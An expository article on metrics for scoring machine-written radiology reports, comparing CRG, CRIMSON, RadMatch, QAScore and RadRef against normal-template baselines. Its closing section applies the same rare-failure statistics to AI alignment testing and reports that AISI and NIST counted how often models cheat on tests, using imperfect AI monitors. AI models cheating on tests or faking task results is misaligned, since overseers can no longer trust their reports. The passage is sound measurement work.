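Here *R* is recall over all the labels together, and *F* is the share of absent findings that the system wrongly reports. CT-CHAT reports 21% of the real findings and 7% of the absent ones, so its *R* − *F* is 0.14. In the template collapse study, Maye-Lasserre and colleagues measured a CRG of 0.472 for CLarGen and 0.368 for CT-CHAT. Those scores correspond to *R* − *F* values of 0.44 and 0.14, so CLarGen's lead is larger than it looks from CRG alone.

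CRG also changes how sure a system must be for mentioning a finding to raise its expected score. Reporting a real finding instead of omitting it gains 2*w* points and a false alarm loses 1, so the finding's probability must exceed *A*/*T*. On CT-RATE that threshold is 19%, well below the 50% that overlap scores imply. But the threshold rises with the share of positive labels in the test set. If 40% of the labels were positive, a system would have a higher expected score if it left out a tumor with a 30% probability. Hamamci and colleagues argue that misses are the greater risk where abnormalities are rare and that over-reporting erodes trust where they are common, but the danger to a patient with a possible tumor is the same in either case.

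CRG applies a single weight to all findings, so it does not favor the rarer ones. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 400 have one finding and 20 have another. A system that detects every case of the common finding and none of the rare one, with no false alarms, has a CRG of 0.91. It would score the same if it instead missed 20 cases of the common finding and detected every case of the rare one.

Hamamci and colleagues did not compare CRG with radiologists' judgments. They tested it only on labels that mark whether a finding is present, although the formula also accepts more detailed labels, such as the type and location of a lung opacity.

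### Giving every finding an equal share

A macro-average does penalize the system in that example. Its F1 is 1 for the common finding and 0 for the rare one, so its average is 0.5. *Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a macro-averaged F1 over 21 chest X-ray labels, including several that CheXbert lacks, such as cavities and windpipe abnormalities.

A language model, Qwen3-14B, marks each label as present or absent in the candidate and in the reference. Six radiologists labeled 300 reports, and the researchers studied the model's mistakes on them to improve its instructions. For example, the model had missed a pneumothorax when a report described only its signs, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung. Revising the instructions and adding examples raised macro-F1 against the radiologists' labels from 0.753 to 0.956. The researchers acknowledge that they revised and tested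 the instructions on the same 300 reports, which probably makes the second figure too high.

They then scored seven report generators on 3,000 other reports from MIMIC-CXR.

| | Micro-averaged F1 | Ran Score (macro-averaged F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-RG4 | 0.498 | 0.333 |
| R2GenGPT | 0.462 | 0.247 |
| Libra | 0.454 | 0.285 |
| RGRG | 0.443 | 0.220 |
| PromptMRG | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| MedKit | 0.382 | 0.164 |
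| XrayGPT | 0.127 | 0.045 |

Every system scored much lower on the macro-average, which suggests that all of them did worse on the rarer findings. Only R2GenGPT and Libra traded places in the ranking. R2GenGPT ranked higher on the micro-average, and radiologists who read 50 reports from each system also preferred it. Their review is weak evidence against macro-averaging, because 50 reports contain few rare findings and the radiologists also considered how concise and well organized the reports were.

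### A few cases can move the average

A macro-average weights every label equally, so it is sensitive to labels with very few positive cases. Judging from the published results, the 300 reports contained only about four fractures, seven pneumothoraces and three cavities or cysts. With the original instructions, the model made ten errors on these three labels. Correcting those ten errors, out of 6,300 labels in total, accounts for nearly a third of the gain in macro-F1.

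If a finding has *n* positive cases and a system detects a share *R* of them, the standard error of its recall, a measure of the expected chance variation, is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}$$

If recall is 50%, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 400 cases and 25 points with four. Suppose 20 findings have 400 cases each, fracture has four, and recall is 50% for all of them. If errors on different findings are independent, fracture adds five times as much variance to the macro-averaged recall as the other 20 findings combined. A system could then move up a ranking by detecting one more fracture.

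A larger test set reduces the noise in measured recall, but only slowly. If fractures were equally common among the 3,000 test reports, there would be about 40 of them, and a measured recall of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%. Averaging recall over a group of rare findings, as Maye-Lasserre and colleagues did with the rarest quarter, also reduces the noise, but the average does not show which finding the system misses.

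### Rarity and severity can disagree

Macro-averaged recall weights each positive case in inverse proportion to the number of cases with that finding. Among the 300 reports that Zhang and colleagues used for their instructions, one fracture therefore counts nearly twice as much as one pneumothorax and almost nine times as much as one case of edema (fluid in the lungs), which about 35 reports mention. These weights do not reflect severity, since edema can be fatal, while the revised instructions led the model to count even healed fractures.

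Rarity is still useful for checking what a system has learned. A system that reports only common findings has probably failed to learn the others, and low recall for rare findings shows this whether or not those findings are dangerous. But as with CIDEr's weights for rare phrases, rarity is a poor guide to harm. A cervical rib, an extra rib at the base of the neck, is unusual but seldom needs treatment, while a moderate pleural effusion is common in hospitals and often needs it.

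### Weighting by the danger to the patient

CRIMSON, a metric that Baharoon and colleagues developed with heart and lung radiologists, weights findings by severity. A language model, GPT-5.2, lists only the abnormal findings in both reports and sorts them into four severity levels.

| Level | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | pneumothorax that threatens the patient's life |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | nodule, moderate pleural effusion |
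| Not actionable | 0.25 | cervical rib, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | age-related wear of the spine |

The level can depend on the patient's age and on the indication (the reason for the examination). Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is abnormal at that age.

When both reports contain a finding, the model checks eight attributes: location, severity, shape, measurements, certainty, change over time, and whether the interpretation is too cautious or too bold. An attribute error that could change treatment has a weight of 0.5, and a negligible one has a weight of 0. Naming the wrong lung is a significant error, but writing "tiny" instead of "small" is not. A measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for a nodule under 6 mm, or 4 mm for a larger one.

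If $w_i$ is the weight of a matched finding and $E_i$ the total weight of its attribute errors, the credit *C* for all matched findings and the score *S* are:

$$C = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}, \qquad S = \frac{C - U}{W}$$

*U* is the total weight of the unsupported findings, and *W* is the total weight of the findings in the reference. When *S* is negative, the score becomes −(*U* − *C*)/(1 + *U* − *C*), which stays above −1 however many unsupported findings the candidate contains.

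Suppose the reference describes an urgent pneumothorax and a cervical rib, so *W* is 1.25.

| Candidate | Calculation | CRIMSON |
|---|---|---|
| Normal template | 0/1.25 | 0 |
| Cervical rib only | 0.25/1.25 | 0.2 |
| Pneumothorax only | 1/1.25 | 0.8 |
| Pneumothorax only, on the wrong side | 0.67/1.25 | 0.53 |
| Pneumothorax and an invented nodule | (1 − 0.5)/1.25 | 0.4 |
| Cervical rib and an invented nodule | −0.25/(1 + 0.25) | −0.2 |

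The second and third candidates each omit one finding, so a plain error count would be the same for both. Baharoon and colleagues assume that a radiologist starts from a normal template and adds the abnormalities, so a score below zero suggests that the draft would take more work to correct than the template.

That zero point applies only when the reference contains an abnormality with a weight above 0. Otherwise a normal report is correct and scores 1, and a report with one invented nodule scores −0.33. If 40% of the patients in a test set have no such abnormality, a normal template used for every patient averages 0.4. An average CRIMSON score therefore means little unless it is compared with the template's score on the same patients.

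### What the severity weights leave out

Because the score is divided by *W*, severity weights only affect how findings within the same report count relative to each other. If a patient's only abnormality is a cervical rib, omitting it lowers the score from 1 to 0, and so does omitting an urgent pneumothorax that is another patient's only abnormality. The two omissions therefore lower the average over patients by the same amount.

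CRIMSON also gives an unsupported finding the same weight as a missed finding of the same level. Suppose a report correctly describes an urgent pneumothorax, and the system also detects a possible nodule. If the nodule is real, mentioning it raises the score from 0.67 to 1. If it is not, mentioning it lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. Mentioning the nodule therefore improves the expected score only when its probability exceeds 60%, compared with 50% for overlap scores. Training a system to maximize CRIMSON would thus reward leaving out doubtful nodules, even though the metric penalizes missing real ones.

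Weighting false and missing findings equally makes sense if the score measures a radiologist's editing work, since both take effort to correct. It makes less sense if the score measures danger to patients, because a radiologist can check a nodule that the draft mentions but may not notice one that it leaves out.

### Agreement with radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON with the number of significant errors that radiologists had counted in ReXVal. The table shows Kendall's tau for each set of 50 candidates. Each set is named after the metric that selected its candidates.

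| | CheXbert set | BERTScore set | RadGraph set | BLEU set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GREEN error count | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON error count | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CRIMSON errors weighted by severity | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's score was ahead of GREEN's on two sets and behind on two, but with 50 candidates per set, none of these differences is clear. Weighting CRIMSON's errors by severity raised agreement on all four sets. The benefit largely disappeared in the final score, probably because of the division by *W*. The radiologists counted errors, but the final score is much higher for a candidate that misses one of five findings than for one that misses the only finding, although each has one error.

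The researchers' second test, RadJudge, consists of 30 cases in ten categories. In each case, a metric must rank several candidates in the order that three radiologists agreed on, or give nearly equal scores to candidates that the radiologists considered equivalent. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, GREEN passed 10, CheXbert 8, BLEU 4 and ROUGE-L 2. But the team that developed CRIMSON also built RadJudge, and its categories closely follow CRIMSON's design. For example, three cases test whether a metric considers the patient's age and indication, and every metric except CRIMSON failed all three. The perfect score confirms that CRIMSON does what its developers intended, but it is poor evidence of how the metric would handle cases that someone else chose.

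RadPref, by the same team, uses ratings instead. Three radiologists rated two candidates for each of 100 references on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers checked whether the difference between a metric's scores for the two candidates followed the difference between their ratings. Of the metrics they tested, CRIMSON agreed most closely with the radiologists. Corbière and colleagues reproduced its tau of 0.64, and their own metric, RadMatch, equaled it. On RadPref's counts of significant errors, however, CRIMSON reached only 0.52, close to GREEN's 0.51.

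In tests by other teams, CRIMSON's lead over GREEN varies with the reports being scored. On RadEval's machine-written reports, Corbière and colleagues measured a tau of 0.23 between CRIMSON's scores and significant errors, compared with a published 0.18 for GREEN. On their CT reports, CRIMSON reached 0.35 and GREEN 0.16, even though CRIMSON's rules were written for chest X-rays.

*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the metrics on ReEvalMed's report pairs. Each metric's cutoff was set to best balance its accuracy on significant errors and on harmless changes. A version of CRIMSON that runs on a smaller model correctly classified 75.0% of the significant errors and 80.5% of the harmless changes, compared with 53.5% and 41.5% for GREEN. FineRadScore had nearly the same average as this version of CRIMSON, with 86.5% and 68.5%.

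### Who decides what is severe?

General language models had trouble telling serious differences from harmless ones. When Lu and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to find and grade the differences in one step, it flagged 98.5% of the significant errors but accepted only 42.5% of the harmless changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 91.5% and accepted 84.0%. Splitting the task into two steps, finding and then grading, helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude much worse at accepting harmless changes.

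CRIMSON's written rules should make its grading more consistent. On errors that both GPT-5.2 and a radiologist identified, they chose the same severity level in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighboring levels, but a difference of one level can double a finding's weight. Scores also vary between runs on the same reports. Corbière and colleagues ran CRIMSON five times on the same pairs and got an identical score every time for 62% of the ReXVal candidates and only 19% of the CT candidates. The averages barely moved, so this variation matters more for judging one report than for comparing systems.

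Counting only the most severe errors brings back the problem of small numbers. RadMatch sorts findings into four severity levels of its own, and Corbière and colleagues tested how well counts of errors at different levels agreed with the radiologists' counts of significant errors on CT. Counting every error gave a tau of 0.38, and dropping the routine ones raised it to 0.45. Keeping only the top two levels lowered it to 0.30, and keeping only the critical errors lowered it to 0.15. Most reports contain no critical error, so counting only those errors cannot rank them.

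### When a normal finding is the answer

CRIMSON excludes normal findings because radiologists differ in how many they write down. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) gives two versions of one chest X-ray report as an example. The exhaustive version comments on lung volumes, nodules and blood vessels, which the minimal version omits. Both mention the only abnormality, hardened deposits in the aorta. A metric that rewards matching normal statements would penalize a candidate report for following a different reporting style from the reference report.

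Corbière and colleagues object that some normal findings answer the question that prompted the examination. If a doctor orders a CT scan because of a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, the most important sentence in the report may be "no pulmonary embolism". CRIMSON does not penalize a candidate report for omitting this pertinent negative. Its formula gives even a blank report on a healthy patient a score of 1.

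RadMatch keeps normal findings and grades them by whether they answer the doctor's question. Omitting "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the scan was ordered to check for one, while omitting a routine normal statement is not an error. This requires the indication, which many collections of reports lack for some patients. *RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a metric that needs no indication. It splits both reports into single statements, does not match statements that contradict each other, and gives normal statements less weight than abnormal ones. In 599 cases, the researchers rewrote a report once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning, and RadSEM scored the synonym version higher in 597. But lowering the weight of all normal statements also lowers the weight of the one that answers the doctor's question.

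Developers still leave normal findings out of scoring. Under the grading instructions in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026), the judge should neither reward agreement with the reference's negative findings nor penalize omitting them. A negative statement counts only if it denies an abnormality that the reference describes.

### Asking each report the same questions

*ReportQA* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reader could get the right information from a report. A language model sorts the reference report into a structure designed by radiologists, with findings and up to 15 attributes such as location, size and severity. Templates turn this structure into multiple-choice questions. The researchers discard questions that a second model can answer without any report, and those it often gets wrong even when given the reference. About 660,000 questions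 remain for 6,857 reports, or nearly 100 per report.

To score a candidate, the second model answers the questions using only the candidate's text. $Q_{\text{pos}}$ is its accuracy on questions about findings in the reference, and *F* is the share of absent findings that the candidate wrongly presents as present. The final score is the harmonic mean of two parts:

$$Q_{\text{neg}} = e^{-\lambda F}, \qquad \text{QAScore} = \frac{2\,Q_{\text{pos}}\,Q_{\text{neg}}}{Q_{\text{pos}} + Q_{\text{neg}}}$$

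The constant λ sets the penalty for false alarms. A candidate that answers none of the questions about the patient's findings scores 0, however many absent diseases it correctly leaves out, so adding normal sentences cannot raise its score. The formula does not penalize a candidate for failing to mention an absent disease, so it too can fail to detect a dropped pertinent negative.

QAScore does not weight findings by rarity or severity. Each question counts equally, so a harmless cyst can count for more than a pneumothorax if the reference gives the cyst's size, shape and margin but mentions the pneumothorax in only three words. Even so, QAScore had a tau of 0.39 with two radiologists' error counts on 100 chest X-ray reports, compared with 0.31 for GREEN and 0.07 for BLEU-4.

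Shi and colleagues also used the questions to compare two ways of using the same image-reading model. In one, the model wrote a whole report and the judge answered the questions from it. In the other, the model answered each question directly. When the researchers withheld the image, the written reports still presented most findings as absent, while the direct answers were slightly more likely to say a finding was present than absent. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from complete reports, in which routine negative statements are common, and that a question about a specific disease hints that it may be there. One model, GPT-4o-mini, scored higher without the image than with it in both settings.

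## A fixed normal template against 23 report models

In the early chest X-ray experiments, submitting the same normal report for every patient beat some published models on text-overlap scores. Corbière and colleagues compared the same kind of template with 23 newer models, counting clinical errors instead of shared words. The template still beat most of the CT models, even though an error count gives no credit for common wording.

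### How RadMatch counts errors

RadMatch, which Corbière and colleagues first published in September 2026, compares a candidate report with a reference report in three steps. A language model, Gemma 4 31B in the main experiments, carries out most of the comparison.

1. It splits each report into single findings, including normal ones, and rates each as critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. It matches findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ, even if one report denies the abnormality or puts it on the other side of the body.
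3. Together with fixed rules, it compares the matched findings on ten attributes, such as location, size and certainty. A difference is major if it would change the patient's management.

The main score is the number of significant errors per report, which is the sum of two counts:

$$\text{significant errors} = \text{misses} + \text{unsupported claims}$$

A finding is significant if it is above the routine level. A miss is a significant finding in the reference that the candidate omits, denies or describes with a major difference. Unsupported claims are mainly significant abnormalities that only the candidate asserts, but they also include some normal statements that contradict the reference.

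In the paper's example, a doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism. The reference report rules it out and describes fluid in the lungs, fluid around both lungs, a slightly enlarged heart and stable spinal wear. The candidate report does not mention an embolism, states that there is no fluid in the lungs, adds a pneumonia and describes the spinal wear as worse. RadMatch counts two misses (the ruled-out embolism and the fluid in the lungs) and one unsupported claim (the pneumonia). The spine error is routine, so it does not count toward the score.

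Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They agreed that 93.6% of the errors it counted were errors, but that only 75 of the 100 errors it labeled significant were significant. They raised ten others from insignificant to significant. RadMatch therefore overstates significance somewhat. The radiologists saw each decision before judging it, so their independent judgments might have differed more from RadMatch's.

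When the researchers prompted the same language model for just the number of significant errors, its totals agreed with radiologists about as well as those from the three-step procedure. The advantage of the three steps is that they count misses and unsupported claims separately.

### Most CT models lose

The researchers built a normal template for each of seven datasets from the training reports. For the chest datasets, the template is a normal report, or findings section, that radiologists often wrote word for word. For the two abdominal datasets, it combines the most common normal sentences. The table shows significant errors per report, then how many models did statistically better than the template, about the same, or worse.

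| | Template | Best model | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chest X-ray** | | | | | |
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.53 | 2.08 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| IU X-ray | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| CheXpert Plus | 2.98 | 2.19 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **CT** | | | | | |
| CT-RATE (chest) | 2.11 | 1.67 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| CTRG-Chest | 2.39 | 2.63 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Merlin-CT (abdomen) | 5.34 | 5.38 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| AMOS-MM (abdomen and pelvis) | 2.41 | 2.79 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

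The three models that beat the template on MIMIC-CXR were CheXagent-2, CheXOne and MAIRA-2, all designed for chest X-rays. The 13 CT models produced 41 runs, where a run is one model on one dataset. Only two runs beat the template, NV-Reason-CT and nnFoundationViT on CT-RATE, and 38 did worse than it.

The template came from each dataset's own training reports, which gave it an advantage in the 27 of 41 runs that tested a model on a dataset outside its training data. The model lost in all 27. In the other 14 runs, the model won two, tied one and lost 11, so unfamiliar data is only part of the explanation. The two versions of HoloCT had 315 of the 399 AMOS-MM test cases in their training data and still made at least 3.49 errors per report. Jolia, a model by several of the same researchers, lost on both abdominal datasets.

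### Fewer misses, more false claims

The results on CT-RATE show how a model can recognize more findings than the template and still score lower. The table includes an empty report for comparison. Recall is the share of significant findings that a report conveyed without a major error.

| | Misses | Unsupported claims | Total | Recall | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 | 38% | 0.250 |
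| nnFoundationViT | 1.34 | 0.57 | 1.91 | 36% | 0.398 |
| Empty report | 2.09 | 0 | 2.09 | 0% | 0 |
| Normal template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 | 12% | 0.448 |
| HoloCT-4B | 1.59 | 0.60 | 2.19 | 24% | 0.421 |
| CT-CHAT | 1.77 | 0.47 | 2.24 | 15% | 0.347 |
| BTB3D | 1.81 | 2.05 | 3.86 | 14% | 0.299 |

HoloCT-4B conveyed twice as many significant findings as the template. It had 0.26 fewer misses per report but 0.34 more unsupported claims, so it made 0.08 more errors per report overall. The template's recall of 12% comes from normal findings that mattered for the patient, such as a suspected disease that the scan ruled out.

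The empty report did as well as the template on CT-RATE, CTRG-Chest and AMOS-MM, so the template's normal sentences contribute almost nothing to its result. The template does well on this score because it never asserts an abnormality.

Some of the models' false claims had little to do with the scan. Merlin reported that the uterus had been removed in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those whose reference report describes a prostate. False claims about removed organs made up over 90% of its 1.52 unsupported claims per report. Without them, its total would fall from 6.50 to about 5.1, below the template's 5.34. A radiologist would notice a hysterectomy in a man's report at once, but RadMatch's rules class any removed organ as notable, so each of these claims counts as a significant error.

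RadMatch can also penalize a model for findings it recognized. If the reference describes a 4.2 cm lung mass and the candidate reports the mass without its size, RadMatch counts a miss, just as it does for a template that calls the lungs normal. On Merlin-CT, the reference descriptions of significant findings that NV-Reason-CT matched included 1,852 sizes, and the model gave only 13 of them. Forgiving all the missing sizes would remove at most 0.36 errors per report, less than the 0.46 by which the model trailed the template.

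The models also received no earlier scans, yet RadMatch can count a major error when they don't call a finding new. Without these errors, nnFoundationViT would beat the template on Merlin-CT, but no other result would change.

### The metric decides the template's rank

Corbière and colleagues also scored the CT reports with other metrics. The table shows the template's rank, where 1 is best.

| | CT-RATE (of 12) | CTRG-Chest (of 11) | Merlin-CT (of 11) | AMOS-MM (of 11) |
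|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| BLEU-4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| RadCliQ | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| GREEN | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| RadMatch, significant errors | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RadMatch, recall | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| CheXbert label F1 | 12 | 11 | – | – |
| RadBERT label F1 | 12 | – | – | – |

On CT-RATE, the same template ranks first of 12 on five metrics and last on two. ROUGE-L and BERTScore reward it for wording it shares with the references. RadGraph F1 and GREEN are clinical metrics, but both give credit for matching normal findings. Label F1 gives credit for correctly reported diseases, and the template reports none.

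NV-Reason-CT made the fewest significant errors on CT-RATE but ranked eighth on ROUGE-L. A developer who relied on ROUGE-L would have preferred the template, which conveys less than a third as many significant findings.

The template did less well on the text metrics for Merlin-CT. The three models that beat it on ROUGE-L were all trained on Merlin-CT reports, so they had probably picked up the dataset's phrasing. Two of those three made clearly more significant errors than the template despite their higher ROUGE-L scores.

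Recall and the error count give conflicting results for a different reason. Recall does not penalize unsupported claims, so a model can raise it by asserting more abnormalities. The error count weights each unsupported claim the same as a miss, which assumes the two are equally harmful.

### How much should a false claim cost?

Let *w* be the cost of an unsupported claim, measured in misses. The total cost of a report is then:

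$$\text{cost} = \text{misses} + w \cdot \text{unsupported claims}$$

By the cost rule for doubtful findings, mentioning a finding pays when its probability *p* satisfies:

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

RadMatch's count sets *w* to 1, so the threshold is 50%, the same as for the simplest overlap score. The researchers recalculated their results with other weights.

| *w* | Probability needed to mention a finding | CT runs that beat the template (of 41) |
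|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 |

If four false claims are as bad as one miss, nearly a third of the runs beat the template. Seven runs had at least as many misses as the template, so they could not beat it at any weight. NV-Reason-CT's win on CT-RATE holds over the widest range of weights, until one false claim counts more than four misses.

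A low weight rewards guessing. In the template collapse study, the radiologists' reports contained an average of 3.43 out of 18 findings. A normal template would miss all 3.43, while a report that listed all 18 findings for every patient would miss none but make an average of 14.57 false claims. Listing everything therefore gets a lower penalty than the normal template when *w* is below 3.43/14.57, or about 0.24. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false claim, the average penalty per patient is 0.73 for listing everything and 3.43 for the normal template.

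At such weights, beating a normal template is weak evidence that a model reads scans, because a report that lists every disease also beats the template. A model should have to beat both, and Hamamci and colleagues designed CRG to give the same score to these two strategies, which ignore the scan.

### Who should choose the weight

Corbière and colleagues chose the template because it is the report "a radiologist would otherwise edit", so *w* could reflect the radiologist's work. Deleting a false claim takes seconds once the radiologist has checked the image, while adding a missed finding requires noticing it first. That suggests a *w* below 1, but checking a draft with several false claims can take longer than starting from a blank page. Setting *w* to 1 is a convention until someone studies reading and editing time, which the researchers name as the next step.

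The answer changes if a doctor acts on the report before a radiologist has read it, because a false claim can lead to another scan, a biopsy or the wrong drug. The weight should also differ between findings. Falsely reporting a collapsed lung could lead to an unnecessary chest tube, but missing one could be fatal. Neither ratio is very informative about small nodules.

The developer of a model is poorly placed to choose the weights, because the number of winning runs ranges from 1 to 13 across defensible weights. The radiologists and referring doctors who will use the reports know more about the consequences, and a hospital could have them set the weights for each use before it sees any results. Publishing misses and unsupported claims separately, as this audit does, also lets others apply their own weights.

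### CT-CHAT repeats abnormal findings too

The audit seems to contradict the study of template collapse, in which Maye-Lasserre and colleagues found that CT-CHAT gave many CT-RATE patients the same normal report and missed most findings. In the audit, CT-CHAT readily reports abnormalities, whether or not the reference mentions them.

| Finding | Asserted when the reference reports it | Asserted when it does not |
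|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 57% | 49% |
| Emphysema | 65% | 58% |
| Lung nodules | 64% | 60% |

The two teams used almost the same patients. Corbière and colleagues left out only 15 of the 1,564 scans, because their slice spacing was unsuitable. They used Gemma instead of RadBERT to identify findings, but that choice hardly affected CT-CHAT's scores in the earlier study. A difference in the prompt, the version of CT-CHAT or the preparation of the scans could have changed the reports themselves.

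The results may also reflect the same behavior. The repeated normal report covers 29% of the scans, so CT-CHAT could still report atelectasis in half of all patients. In the template collapse study, CT-CHAT's average recall over 18 findings was 16.4%. If its recall was 57%, 65% and 64% for the three findings above, it averaged about 7% for the other 15. CT-CHAT may therefore have written a normal report for some patients and the same few common abnormalities for many of the rest.

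On either account, CT-CHAT's claims depend little on the image. If a quarter of patients have atelectasis, a positive report from CT-CHAT raises the probability from 25% to only 28%. NV-Reason-CT reported atelectasis in 47% of the studies whose reference reports it and 11% of the others, so its positive report would raise the probability to 59%.

CT-CHAT's total of 0.47 unsupported claims per report probably excludes most of these false claims. RadMatch treats minimal atelectasis and nodules under 6 mm as routine, so a model can repeatedly report them in error without raising its count of significant errors.

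### When the reference is incomplete

RadMatch may count a real finding as unsupported because the radiologist left it out of the report. Such omissions put the models at a disadvantage against the template, which asserts no abnormalities.

Corbière and colleagues calculated that the most favorable run on each dataset would match the template if 3% of its unsupported claims were excused on Merlin-CT, 43% on CTRG-Chest and 69% on AMOS-MM. These figures assume that excused claims only stop counting as errors. If the claims are true, the template has also missed those findings, so each correction narrows the gap by two errors. About half as many corrections are then enough, or roughly 22% on CTRG-Chest and 35% on AMOS-MM.

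The calculation shows only how incomplete the references would have to be, so their actual incompleteness is still unknown. Radiologists in Kontogeorgis and colleagues' chest X-ray study rejected nearly a third of the original reports, which is a reason to take the objection seriously. But a flawed reference does not make a model's extra claims true. Radiologists would have to check those claims against the CT scans to settle the question.

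### Scoring a report against the image

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference report. Comparing a candidate report with a reference cannot reveal a finding that both omit. In practice, there is also no reference when a system drafts a report, because the radiologist has not written one yet.

RadRef works on chest X-rays and a list of 69 findings. An image model, MedGemma-27B, answers two opposite questions about each one: whether it is present and whether the chest is free of it. Averaging the answers gives a belief *I* between 0 and 1, and a model that says yes to both questions ends up near 0.5. A second model describes the image five times without prompting about particular findings, and repeated mentions can raise the belief. A language model then records what the report states about each finding, which earns:

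$$s = \begin{cases} I - 0.75 & \text{if the report asserts it} \\ 0.25 - I & \text{if the report denies it} \\ 0 & \text{if the report does not mention it} \end{cases}$$

RadRef gives more weight to findings that are relevant to the reason for the examination and to those to which the image model assigns high confidence. It adds up the results and divides the total by a maximum for that image. A report that leaves out a real finding loses the credit for it.

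The formula also involves a choice of *w*. When the image model is certain, a correct assertion earns 0.25 and a false one loses 0.75. Asserting a finding therefore raises the expected score only when belief in it exceeds 75%, and between 25% and 75% it is best to leave the finding out. Used as a training goal, RadRef would discourage doubtful findings even more than RadMatch's count does.

When RadRef gave different scores to two ReXVal reports on the same X-ray, it agreed with the radiologists about which had fewer errors 73.1% of the time. GREEN reached 73.9% and CRIMSON 76.9%, both using the reference report. But RadRef gave both reports the same score in 38% of the pairs. Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists count omissions in a generated report and the original report for each of 100 other X-rays. RadRef's ranking of the two reports had a tau of 0.295 with the radiologists'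 average counts, compared with 0.386 between the radiologists, but both estimates are imprecise.

RadRef's accuracy depends on its image model. With MedGemma-4B, a smaller version, agreement on ReXVal fell to 43.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even with the recommended model, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored below zero, the score of an empty report. Nobody checked whether the radiologists or the image model were wrong in those cases.

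An empty report is also useful for testing other metrics. On 150 X-rays, Schwartz and colleagues counted how often each metric scored an empty report above the one written by MAIRA-2, one of the models that beat the normal template on MIMIC-CXR. They counted a tie as half a win.

| | Empty report wins |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

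A normal template could score higher on RadRef than an empty report because each correct denial earns credit. In the paper's worked example, the radiologist's report earned 0.08 for stating that there was no pneumothorax and 0.01 for reporting a probable pleural effusion. The image model's prediction was almost certain for the first and less certain for the second. MAIRA-2's report omitted the effusion but denied the pneumothorax, so it lost 0.01 and kept the 0.08.

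## Measuring rare failures in AI alignment

Alignment testing checks whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. Current models usually do, so testers face much the same difficulty as researchers who evaluate radiology models on mostly healthy patients. The failures that matter, such as explaining how to make a weapon or faking the result of a task, may be too rare to affect an average score, or even to occur during the test.

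### How many tests a rare failure takes

If a model fails at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* random tests show no failure is:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-r)^n$$

If a model fails once in every 10,000 uses on average, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. Setting the formula equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

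| Tests, all without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Real tests are usually near the top of this table. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

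Comparing two models takes even more tests. If one fails once in 10,000 uses and the other fails twice in 10,000, then 100,000 tests of each would produce about 10 and 20 failures, a difference that chance could explain.

The arithmetic also holds only if testers recognize every failure. Nobody can read a million outputs, so a second model often checks them. Suppose this checker detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs. In a million outputs with 100 failures, it flags 90 failures and about 10,000 good outputs, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

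Two government bodies have dealt with this problem when counting how often models cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model as a monitor to review each run. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by checking it against cheating that people had identified. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and cautions that its figures reflect what its review tool detected rather than how a model behaves in absolute terms. Human review of flagged cases removes false alarms but cannot find failures the tool missed.

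### Judges that reward style

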